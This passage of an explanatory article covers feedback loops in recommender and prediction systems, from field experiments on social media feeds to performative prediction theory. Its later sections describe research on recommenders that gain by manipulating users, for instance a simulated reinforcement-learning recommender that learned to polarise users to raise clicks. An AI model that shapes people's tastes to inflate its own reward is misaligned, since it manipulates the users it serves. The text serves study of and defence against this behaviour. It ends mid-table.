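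The researchers think switching off the algorithm had so little effect because users kept following accounts they had found through it. Someone who follows an activist will also see that activist's posts in the chronological feed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, conservative accounts' share of posts in that feed ended up 9 percentage points higher for those who spent the experiment on the algorithmic feed than for those who did not.

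This explanation has less support than the change in attitudes. Of the people who stayed on the chronological feed, 8.0% followed a conservative account, compared with 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on. This comparison includes only 556 people, so the difference amounts to about ten people. The comparison of feed content also uses a small group.

Gauthier and colleagues also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same users. People already using it followed much the same accounts after seven weeks without it as those who kept it, and the researchers infer from this that its effects last. People who choose a chronological feed may respond differently for reasons the researchers couldn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control. Differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics did not explain why switching the algorithm on had effects and switching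 it off did not.

Following an account is uncertain evidence of a new taste, because the user may have liked such posts already and only needed to find someone who wrote them. The account's posts also keep arriving until the user unfollows it, even if the interest has gone. The survey answers are better evidence that the users themselves changed, because they don't depend on what the feed showed that day. But an opinion about a criminal investigation is different from a taste for a certain kind of post, and the study did not test whether people's new opinions changed their later recommendations.

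### Meta's experiment in the 2020 election

An earlier experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse-chronological feed during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

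Despite these changes, the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation. Related Meta experiments, which reduced content from like-minded sources or the number of reshared posts, did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess.

The result is good evidence that a chronological feed would not have quickly changed users' politics during that election, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm had never influenced them. The experiment would also have found no effect if users had formed opinions under the algorithm and kept them.

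The X experiment shows that this kind of lasting influence is plausible, since switching the algorithm on had an effect and switching it off did not. But Meta's algorithm may not have had such an influence, because the platforms carry different content and their owners may have different aims. The Meta study also didn't test switching the algorithm on for new users.

### The campaign that kept people awake

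Luo and colleagues studied a case where users' responses appear to have changed the recommender. In spring 2022, a Chinese video platform ran a campaign against late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities, including actors, singers and a pianist, recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group and raised the scores of the reminder videos for them between 1 and 5 a.m., which made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it. The boost ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed. Everyone else had the normal feed, and Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group.

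Use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the treatment group during the campaign, and total use was 2.18% higher. In the treatment group, 18.5% of people received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the whole effect came from the people who received a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93%. This is a large response to one video among the about 400 a typical user receives in a day.

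The effect also outlasted the campaign. In the weekly figures, late-night use was 13.8% higher in the campaign week, 6.9% higher a week later and still 3.6% higher after eight weeks. Total use remained nearly 1% higher for six weeks.

The campaign may have worked as intended for some people. Among users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

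### How one video could change later recommendations

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated users' taste for celebrity content, and that the campaign provided the data to correct it. In their model, θ is the share of such content that suits a group of users best, and m is the recommender's estimate of θ. The recommender shows a share m, and people watch most when m equals θ. New data would move the estimate to

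(1 − ω)m + ωθ

where ω is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the data are more informative. Changing the feed has a cost, however, so the platform does so only if the estimate moves by more than a certain threshold.

Suppose θ is 0.5, m is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.1. Users see little celebrity content, so ordinary viewing reveals little about whether they like it, and ω might be only 0.1. The estimate would then move by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which is below the threshold, so the feed would not change. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2 and the share of celebrity content rises to 0.3. The share stays there after the campaign ends, and people keep watching more celebrity content than before.

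The feed changed in ways that partly fit this account. Over the following eight weeks, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the treatment group than in the control group, anime a 2.5% larger share, and videos about books a 2.4% smaller share. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment before the campaign. Time spent on live streams, which the boost did not affect, stayed the same.

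The platform assigned users at random, so this is good evidence that the campaign changed later recommendations and viewing. Both groups used the same recommender, which learned partly from the treated users' behaviour, so they may have differed less than they would have with separate recommenders.

The evidence that the campaign uncovered a taste for celebrity content is weaker. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations was only 0.6% larger in the eight weeks after the campaign, a much smaller gain than for games. One possible reason is that people watch different things at 2 a.m. than at midday, so more late-night use would change the daily mix of videos even if the recommender's estimate of their tastes stayed the same.

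The model also predicts that the campaign would most affect users who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender would have been least certain about them. The estimates follow this pattern. The estimated share of celebrity content rose by up to 1.7% in the middle groups and hardly changed among users who had seen the most. But the differences between groups are too small to rule out chance.

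### Had the campaign found a taste or created one?

The extra viewing is created demand in either case, because the control group shows how much people would have watched without the campaign. It was also latent demand if users already had a taste for the additional videos, and Luo and colleagues believe they did. But their model can't test this, because it keeps θ constant before, during and after the campaign, which amounts to assuming that tastes didn't change.

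In almost every category, users in the treatment group became more likely to watch what the platform recommended. Luo and colleagues attribute these higher conversion rates to better selection within each category, as with the woman whose site became better at choosing cooking videos. But the rates could also have risen because users had become keener to watch.

Luo and colleagues consider whether the reminders acted as advertisements for celebrity content. If so, conversion rates should have risen most for celebrity videos and the categories closest to them, but the increases were spread widely. The reminders might instead have made people fonder of the platform as a whole. Luo and colleagues can't rule this out, though they point out that such people would probably have watched more live streams too.

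Better evidence would come from measurements on which the two explanations disagree:

| Measurement | If the campaign found an existing taste | If the campaign created the taste |
|---|---|---|
| Share watched of a random set of videos, before and after | About the same | Higher afterwards for the promoted kind |
| Response to the first few videos of that kind | Already strong | Weak at first, then stronger |
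| Late-night use if the recommender does not update | Returns to normal after the campaign | Stays higher |

A random set of videos would help because the recommender doesn't choose it. If users watch a larger share of such a set after the campaign, better selection can't be the reason.

To test the effect of updating, the platform could show reminders to two groups and leave the recommender unchanged for one of them. If the campaign only corrected the recommender's estimate, late-night use in that group should return to normal once the campaign ended, because its feed would be the same as before. If late-night use stayed high, the users must have changed. They might have acquired a taste, or they might have got used to opening the app at 2 a.m. Their responses to random videos would help distinguish these explanations.

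The first responses are harder to interpret, since people sometimes need several tries to discover that they like something. In Chaney and colleagues' model, users don't know part of an item's value until they have chosen it. People who discover this value look for more, although what they can enjoy has not changed. It is debatable whether a site that leads them to this discovery has found a taste or created one.

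In a broader experiment, a site could promote opera to a random half of its users and wrestling to the other half, then offer everyone the same mix of both. If each group then prefers what the site promoted to it, the promotion caused the difference between the groups. If a site can bring out almost any taste in almost anyone, latent taste doesn't explain why people have one taste and not another, even if one can still say that everyone had a latent taste for both.

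Even clear evidence that users had a latent taste for the videos would not show that they wanted to stay up watching them. Someone can enjoy every clip and still wish they had gone to bed earlier, and viewing time doesn't capture that wish. Luo and colleagues leave open how users' wellbeing was affected and suggest that future experiments also survey users.

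## Performative prediction: the general theory

The road planner, the patrol urn and the simulated shoppers all go through the same cycle of prediction, action and retraining. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) described this cycle in a form general enough to cover all three. Their framework distinguishes a model that retraining leaves unchanged from a model that has the lowest error on the data that results from using it.

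### The distribution map

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it predicts, and z for one data point. Usually z is a pair (x, y), where x is the allocator's data about a person or place and y is the outcome for that person or place. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on z. A common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and y.

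Textbook machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution, whichever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replace that fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data once model θ is in use. For a program that directs police patrols, D(θ) would describe the city's crime records when officers patrol according to θ. Changes in behaviour, records and preferences all enter D(θ) in the same way, so the theory covers all three but doesn't distinguish between them.

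The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice here because the model both makes the predictions and shapes the data. A performatively optimal model, θ_PO, is one with the lowest performative risk.

A performatively stable model, θ_PS, meets a different condition. It has the lowest loss of any model on the data from D(θ_PS), with those data held fixed. Retraining follows the rule

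θ_(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ), with z from D(θ_t)

so an allocator that retrains a stable model gets the same model back.

An allocator can check stability by refitting its model on its own records and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is much harder to check. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, checking it requires knowing how every other possible model would have performed on the data that model would have produced. The allocator would therefore need a counterfactual baseline for each one.

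### A coin whose odds depend on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts that heads will come up with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is

1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the pattern that exists without any feedback, and ε is the strength of the feedback. Suppose both are 0.2.

The coin flip could represent whether a visitor to a video site watches a football video, with heads meaning that they do. X is 1 for people who tend to like football videos and −1 for people who tend not to. If θ is 0, the model predicts a 50% chance of watching for everyone and has no influence, and 70% of the people with X = 1 watch.

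An engineer who fits the model to these data gets θ = 0.2 and correctly predicts that 70% of fans will watch. But once the site uses that model, the proportion of fans who watch rises to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 74%. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24, and further rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496. The sequence approaches the stable model, θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, which correctly predicts that 75% of fans will watch when the site uses it.

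The optimal model is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333. It predicts that 83.3% of fans will watch, when only 76.7% do.

| Model | θ | Prediction for fans | Fans who watch | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from wrong odds | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

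The best model gets the odds wrong because doing so makes fans easier to predict. If the true probability is q and the prediction is p, the average squared loss is q(1 − q) + (q − p)². The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the forecaster knew the exact odds, and it is largest when q is 50%. The optimal model overstates how many fans will watch, which adds 0.0044 to the second term. But the overstatement also moves fans' probability of watching further from 50%, which reduces the first term by 0.0086.

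Retraining would move the model away from the optimum. Refitting the optimal model once to the data it generates would give θ = 0.267, and later rounds would bring it back towards 0.25. In this example the loss would rise by only about 2%.

Created demand among fans, relative to a model with no influence, is 5 percentage points under the stable model and 6.7 under the optimal one. Among the other viewers, it is -5 and -6.7 percentage points.

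### When retraining settles

In the coin example, each round of retraining cuts the distance to the stable model to a fifth. Perdomo and colleagues prove that something similar happens whenever the data depend weakly enough on the model.

Suppose the parameters θ of two versions of a model differ by a distance d. The data they produce then differ by at most εd, where ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. The difference between two distributions here is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. A change of that size in the data changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd, where β is the smoothness of the loss. Retraining finds the point where the slope is zero. If the slope rises by at least γ for each unit of θ, a property called strong convexity, that point moves by at most βεd/γ.

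So retraining leaves two models at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were before. If this ratio, often written ρ, is below 1, or equivalently if ε is less than γ/β, every round brings them closer. Retraining then leads to a single stable model from any starting point. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so ρ equals ε, which is 0.2.

The planner who kept setting a road's capacity equal to its current traffic followed the same kind of rule. On a logarithmic scale, each round multiplied the distance to the final capacity by the elasticity, so the capacity settled only when the elasticity was below 1.

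Settling can take a long time, even when the theorem guarantees it. If each round multiplies the distance by exactly ρ, cutting it to a hundredth takes 3 rounds when ρ is 0.2, 44 when it is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99. With ρ at 0.9, a site that retrains every night would need about six weeks. A highway agency that revises its plans every five years would need 220 years, and other conditions would change in that time. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that ρ also determines whether an allocator can put reliable margins of error around its predictions once the system has settled.

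### When it doesn't settle

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. One of their examples fits the navigation service that sends concert-goers down a country road. Let θ be the predicted probability that the road will jam. If θ is at least 1/2, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If θ is lower, they all take it and it jams.

Suppose a service predicts 0 for a clear road and 1 for a jam. When it predicts 0, the road jams, so the service retrains to predict 1. Everyone then avoids the road, and the service retrains to predict 0 again. Its prediction is wrong every time, and no stable model exists. The optimal prediction is 1/2, which keeps the road clear and has a squared loss of 0.25, compared with a loss of 1 for predicting either 0 or 1.

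The trouble comes from the cut-off at 1/2, where a tiny change in the prediction completely changes the outcome. Cut-offs are common among allocators. PredPol sent officers to the 20 boxes with the highest predicted rates and none to the twenty-first. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's chance of graduating jumps at the risk score that decides who gets extra help. They conclude that the theorem's smoothness assumption rules out many important uses of prediction.

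That may be a little too pessimistic for large populations. If students' scores are spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few of them across the cut-off, so the data as a whole change gradually. The jam example is extreme because every driver gets the same prediction.

Retraining can also fail when people respond smoothly but strongly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model still exists in this case if the loss is convex and the parameters are bounded, but it can be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists expect no fast method. This holds even with a squared loss and data that change linearly with the model. It is a worst-case result about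 models with many parameters, though, and a planner with a single number to set could search for the stable value.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the allocator choose at random among several models. Suppose the navigation service retrains on all its past records instead of only the latest. Starting from 0, its predictions are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, and they approach 0.5. If the service then picks one of its past models at random each time, almost no fixed prediction would have a lower average loss on the resulting data. Farina and Perdomo call such a mixture stable and prove that many common training methods produce one, however people respond to the predictions.

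The guarantee is broad, but achieving it may take many model releases. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo note that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their faster method needs a number of releases roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so such a platform could need decades for a model with a thousand parameters. They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the allocator wants high precision.

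### How retraining can settle on the worst model

A stable model may still perform badly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. In the coin example, this limit is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.083. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that L is often so large that the limit is uninformative. They construct a case where retraining converges to the worst model available.

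Their loss function is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

and every data point equals εθ. To give this a meaning, let θ be the level of service on a bus route, from 0 for no buses to 1 for a full timetable, and let z be the fares taken per unit of service. With β and γ both set to 1, θz is the total fare income, θ²/2 is the cost of running the buses, and the loss is the cost minus the income. Let ε be 0.75, so that z = 0.75θ. More frequent buses attract more passengers to each bus.

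An operator who treats z as fixed makes the most profit by setting θ equal to z. At full service, z is 0.75, so the operator cuts service to 0.75. Passengers respond to the worse timetable, z falls to 0.5625, and the operator cuts again.

| Service level θ | Profit expected from the last round's data | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.141 |
| 0.563 | 0.158 | 0.079 |
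| 0.422 | 0.089 | 0.044 |
| 0 (final) | 0 | 0 |

Judged by the latest figures, every cut looks like an improvement, but it leaves the operator worse off. The process ends with no buses and no profit, though the full timetable would have earned 0.25 in every round.

The performative risk in this example is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Retraining converges to θ = 0 whenever ε, the strength of the feedback, is below γ/β, which is 1 here. But θ = 0 has the lowest risk only if ε is also below γ/(2β), which is 0.5. When ε is between 0.5 and 1, retraining converges to the point with the highest risk.

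Miller and colleagues chose their formula to prove that this can happen, so it isn't evidence of how often it happens. But the bus version resembles the spiral of cuts that Mogridge and colleagues described in the 1980s, when passengers left for new roads. Miller and colleagues also give conditions under which performative risk has a single lowest point, which makes the risk easier for an allocator to minimise directly.

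### Applying the definitions to the patrol urn

Stability can also mislead in the urn model of patrols that Ensign and colleagues used. When two areas have equal crime and the program uses only incidents that officers discover, each area's share of new records matches its share of patrols. Every split of the patrols, including 95% to 5%, is therefore performatively stable, and the ratio ρ is exactly 1.

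Performative risk is lowest when one area is abandoned. If area A gets a share x of the patrols, the average squared loss in predicting whether the next record will come from A is x(1 − x). This loss is highest at one half, the fair split, which matches the true crime rates. It is zero when every patrol goes to the same area, because the next record is then certain to come from there.

The mathematics is correct, but the loss depends on recorded crime, and the framework has no separate variable for unrecorded crime. When an allocator changes the record, performative risk can be low simply because the record has become easy to predict.

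### Forecasts that pass every test

The stable coin model predicts that 75% of fans will watch, and 75% do. An auditor who compared its predictions with the outcomes would find no error and no sign that the model had raised the figure from 70%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that this problem is general.

Perdomo considers a forecaster who announces a probability p of an outcome y for each person, based on known features x. The forecast may influence y in any way, but it doesn't change x. An auditor's test is a function c(x, p), and the forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) is close to zero. If c is always 1, the test checks whether the forecasts are right on average. If c is 1 for women over 60 who received a forecast of 30% and 0 for everyone else, it checks whether the outcome occurred for about 30% of those women.

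If a forecaster passes a large set of tests, none of those tests can distinguish the real outcomes from simulated outcomes drawn using the forecaster's own probabilities.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always pass such tests and gives a method for doing so. The forecaster makes predictions one at a time, choosing each so that its likely errors offset earlier ones. After n rounds, the forecaster uses a rule picked at random from those rounds for each new person. The remaining error on the tests shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data roughly halves it. This result goes further than the 1954 replies to Morgenstern, which assumed that the outcome has no sudden jumps and gave no practical method for finding an accurate forecast.

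A forecast can pass the tests without being useful. In Perdomo's example, the forecaster knows nothing about individuals. If the forecast p is 0.5 or less, the event happens with probability p + 0.01, and if p is higher, it happens with probability p − 0.01. No single forecast is exactly right. But if the forecaster chooses between 0.5 and 0.501 with equal probability, the average forecast and the event's overall probability are both 0.5005. A test would detect an error only if it treated those two nearly identical forecasts very differently.

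This forecaster's squared loss is about 0.25, which is no better than guessing. A forecaster who always announced 0 would have a loss of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time. So a forecaster can pass the tests and still have almost the highest possible performative risk. Perdomo also proves that passing the right set of tests makes a forecaster stable, which explains how both can be true.

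All these tests are limited by using data from a single forecaster. If an auditor could change the forecast from 0.5 to 1, the event's frequency would rise from 51% to 99%. Accuracy therefore can't show how much a platform steers its users. Measuring that requires comparing what happens when the platform acts differently.

### Changing people or learning about them

The results so far mostly concern an allocator that learns from everyone its model affects. In practice, an agency often tries a model on some people before using it on many others. *Performative Learning Theory*, the source of the Bavarian job centre example, studies what the agency can learn from the trial if people react to the predictions. Its other example is a navigation company that tests a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area.

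The paper proves upper limits on how much worse a model could do on new people than the agency expects. One part of these limits comes from sampling error and shrinks as the trial gets larger. Another part grows with m/n, where n is the number of people in the trial and m is the number whose data changed after the predictions. If the app changes the routes of 10% of test drivers, testing ten times as many drivers does not shrink this second part. When people respond strongly to predictions, this part can also grow exponentially with the number of retraining rounds.

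This is why the paper claims there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A job centre that trains more people changes more of its own records, which makes them a less reliable guide to new jobseekers. In the worst case, the people in the trial make the predictions come true and everyone else makes them fail. For example, San Francisco drivers might all follow the app and confirm its forecasts, while drivers elsewhere act in ways that prove the forecasts wrong.

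The researchers illustrated the limits with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had a change in at least one recorded characteristic within 14 days. With 95% confidence, a model retrained on the changed data would have a loss on new people at most 0.3 higher than its loss in training. The 3% who changed accounted for 0.29 of that 0.3. This guarantee is weak, since a model that gave everyone a 50% chance of staying unemployed would have a loss of 0.69.

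The true gap could be far smaller, because the proof allows for the most damaging reaction possible. Records of past predictions are rarely available, so the exercise couldn't show how many of the 1,816 changes a prediction had caused. In a second exercise, the researchers simulated training for between 1% and 50% of jobseekers, assuming everyone trained found work. The guarantee weakened as more people received training.

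The paper suggests using the original model for new people, contrary to the habit of always retraining on the latest data, and using the changes seen in the trial to estimate how strongly these people will react. The original model has the tightest guarantee, though it may not always predict best.

An allocator can do better when more is known about the reaction to it. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's error after release using only data collected before release. The method requires knowing what type of change the model will cause, such as a linear shift in how often each outcome occurs.

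### Lasting effects of past models

In the basic theory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, people always react to a model as if it were the first one the allocator had used. If a site switched from model A to model B and back to A, its data would return to exactly what they were before the first switch.

A map that depends only on the current system fits drivers who check a navigation app each morning much better than it fits people whose tastes have changed. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm on changed which accounts people followed, but switching it off for existing users made little difference. Such a map can't produce this pattern if the two groups were otherwise alike.

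Brown and colleagues proposed a version with memory, which Farina and Perdomo summarise as

D_t = (1 − α)D_(t−1) + αD(θ_t)

where D_t is the distribution of the data in round t, and α, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adjustment. If α is 0.2, only a fifth of a new model's eventual effect appears after one round, and about two-thirds after five. An allocator that measured its influence after one round would greatly underestimate it, as a highway agency would if it stopped counting induced traffic a year after a road opened. Even in this version, the effect of an old model fades away in the end, which may not be true of a habit or a move to a new suburb.

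Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on past models in any way. They show that many training methods eventually do about as well as the best single model, judged on the data that actually appeared. This comparison doesn't account for the fact that a different model would have led to different data.

More basically, nobody seems to have recorded a distribution map for a real system, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no attempt. Researchers would have to deploy many models and record the results of each, which could be expensive or unethical, and they would still know nothing about the models they hadn't tried. The sensitivity of a real police program or recommender is therefore unknown, as is whether the system meets the condition for retraining to settle. More is known about roads, because elasticity corresponds to ρ for a planner who builds to match traffic. The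 estimates near 1 for American interstates would put such a planner close to the point where the loop never settles.

### Several allocators at once

The basic theory also assumes a single allocator, but traffic on a road may depend on advice from several navigation apps, each retrained on journeys the others have influenced.

According to Farina and Perdomo, Narang and colleagues proved that retraining still settles if the square root of the sum of the apps' squared ratios, √(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …), is below 1. This condition becomes harder to meet as more apps join. An app with a ratio of 0.6 would settle on its own, and so would two such apps together, since their combined value is 0.85. With three, the value is 1.04 and the guarantee no longer applies.

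Farina and Perdomo's random mixtures avoid this condition too, for any number of allocators. The mixture is then stable in that no app could reduce its own loss by changing its model while the others carried on as before. Drivers might still get home sooner if the apps coordinated their advice.

### Whether the result is good for anyone

With a loss like squared error, performative risk measures how well an allocator predicts, not whether people are better off. In Perdomo's example, always forecasting 0 makes the event very rare, and always forecasting 1 makes it nearly certain. Both forecasts have a loss of 0.01, so performative risk ranks them equally, even if the event is a burglary.

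A successful allocator can also look bad by this measure. When the Bavarian job centre's training works, its predictions turn out wrong, so a job centre that trained nobody might well have a more accurate model.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, criticise the literature on performative prediction for treating performative effects as a technical problem to solve. They argue that an agency should judge a model by comparing the results of using it with the results of what the agency did before. They think that whose desired effects should count is a political question, and that the people with a stake in the result should settle it, not the technicians.

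Perdomo notes that an allocator can also choose a loss of −y, where y is the outcome. This loss rewards a model for increasing y instead of predicting it. A job centre could use it to favour models that get more people into work, and a video site could use it to favour models that increase the number of minutes watched.

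## When a system gains by changing demand

A video site that trains its recommender to maximise viewing time can raise its score by getting better at finding videos that people already like, or by changing people so that they watch more. If the score counts only minutes, the training rewards both equally.

In many of the loops described so far, the system isn't rewarded for changing demand. A patrol program fits its forecasts to past crime records, and any extra records its patrols produce are a side effect that its training doesn't reward. But when a recommender scores higher because people's tastes have changed, further training will tend to strengthen whatever changed them.

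### Control incentives

A causal influence diagram shows which parts of a decision problem affect which others. For an allocator whose users may change, the main chain is

allocation → user's state → later signal → reward

The user's state includes tastes, habits and circumstances, such as whether they own a car. A second arrow, for the record channel, runs straight from the allocation to the signal.

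*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive. Suppose a site shows a woman one video a day for ten days and earns a point for each click. She clicks on 50% of cooking videos and 40% of football videos, but once she has seen one football video, her chance of clicking on each later one rises to 70%. Showing her cooking every day earns 5 points on average, while showing her football every day earns 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7, the highest average the site can achieve.

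We can test for a control incentive by keeping the football videos but giving her the interest in football she would have had after watching only cooking videos. The same plan then earns 10 × 0.4, or 4 points. Because the reward changes, the site has a control incentive over her interest in football. If she had clicked on 70% of football videos from the start, the site would show the same videos but have no such incentive.

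Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over something exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. Whether the incentive actually exists then depends on the numbers. For example, if one football video raised her chance of clicking only to 45%, the site would do better to show cooking every day.

The definition leaves out side effects. A site that earned a flat fee for every video it showed might still change a viewer's tastes, but those tastes would not affect its reward. The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws it must already know what affects what. For recommenders, the field experiments on social media feeds could only partly establish the arrow from videos to tastes.

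### From incentive to behaviour

An allocator is likely to learn to create demand if four premises hold:

1. Its training scores it on signals that arrive after it acts.
2. Its actions can move those signals by changing people.
3. The training can find actions that do this.
4. No penalty, rule or reviewer stops it.

The first premise fails for a one-step predictor because it learns by comparing its predictions with outcomes already on record, which those predictions can't change. Ordinary retraining therefore leads to a stable model rather than the optimal one, which gains by overstating demand. Acting on the predictions can still change people, but the predictor's training doesn't reward those changes.

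A system trained to get the next click is a less clear case. It can gain by affecting the user's mood just before the click, but not by giving up a click today to build a taste that leads to more clicks later. In the example, it would show cooking every day.

All four premises can hold for a planner trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise total reward over many steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system a control incentive over every later state and reward. A system trained on one step at a time has this incentive only within the current step.

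Planners usually discount the future, multiplying a reward n rounds ahead by γⁿ, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the woman watched for only two days, starting with football would lose 0.1 clicks on the first day and gain 0.2 on the second, so the planner would gain overall if γ were above 0.5. Over ten days, γ only has to be above about one-third. With enough rounds, even a planner that discounts the future fairly heavily can gain by changing her taste.

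The third premise is the hardest to judge. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) distinguishes a system that could learn to gain by changing users from one that has learned to do so. The second system's recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' tastes.

Their simulated recommender showed each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing articles from the opposing side strengthened users' preference for their own side. With left-wing users, the recommender used about the first quarter of the session to identify their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, before returning to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It learned to polarise four of the five user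 types, all except the centrist.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users and chose a learning method that is certain to find the best plan eventually. Their result shows that training can find a plan of this kind, but a real site has millions of items, and its users' behaviour is far less certain. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), adding a reinforcement learning component to YouTube's recommender changed watch time by less than 1% in live tests. One set of results covered only five days, which is too short to detect slow changes in taste.

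Training on simulated users could make long plans easier to find, because a system can try them without waiting for real people to respond. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes such a simulator, which draws on 636 million recorded reactions from 2.5 million users. It predicts from a user's history whether they will like, share, save, dislike or comment on the next item.

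### How short-sighted learners came to invest

Training a system to value only the present seems an easy way to make the first premise fail. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that it does not always work. In one of their tests, a learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

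| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the reward in the current round by 0.5 and lowers it in the next round by 1. A learner that values only the current round should therefore defect every time, even though it would earn more in the long run by cooperating. Cooperation is a sign that the learner is giving up reward now to improve its own future data.

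In the other test, a learner predicted two random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below zero. The best prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other perfectly predictable in the next round, so the learner could accept a larger error now for a smaller one later.

Most of the simple learners passed these tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The learners often failed when the populations were large. Each copy still learned from immediate rewards, but selection favoured copies whose earlier, lower-reward actions were now raising their rewards.

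This happened even when selection was based on a single round. A copy that tended to cooperate had probably cooperated in the previous round, so it was already receiving the benefit. A similar correlation distorted Q-learning, the method Kasirzadeh and Evans used. Without selection, and set to maximize only the immediate reward, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefits the next learner to arrive. In most versions of the test, this reduced cooperation to near the level of simple learners. With only ten learners and selection in every round, cooperation was still as high as 20%.

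Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Users became more interested in any topic the site put at the top of the page, and those who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it changed users more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. The simulation was designed to let the recommender influence users, so the result shows only that selection can increase that influence.

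Companies also select between systems. If a site runs several recommenders for a month and keeps the one whose users watch the most, it may keep the one that changed its users the most, even though each recommender was trained only to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this case, but the mechanism would be the same.

### A penalty for shifting tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and long-run recommenders on the same simulated users. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle and could drift towards whatever the user expected to be shown. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

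The researchers measured engagement, which they defined as how well the chosen items suited users' tastes at the time. They also scored the same items against users' original tastes, and against the tastes users would have developed if the site had recommended items at random. To apply their penalty, they trained the recommender on the sum of all three scores.

| Training | Engagement | Judged by original tastes | Judged by tastes under random recommendations |
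|---|---|---|---|
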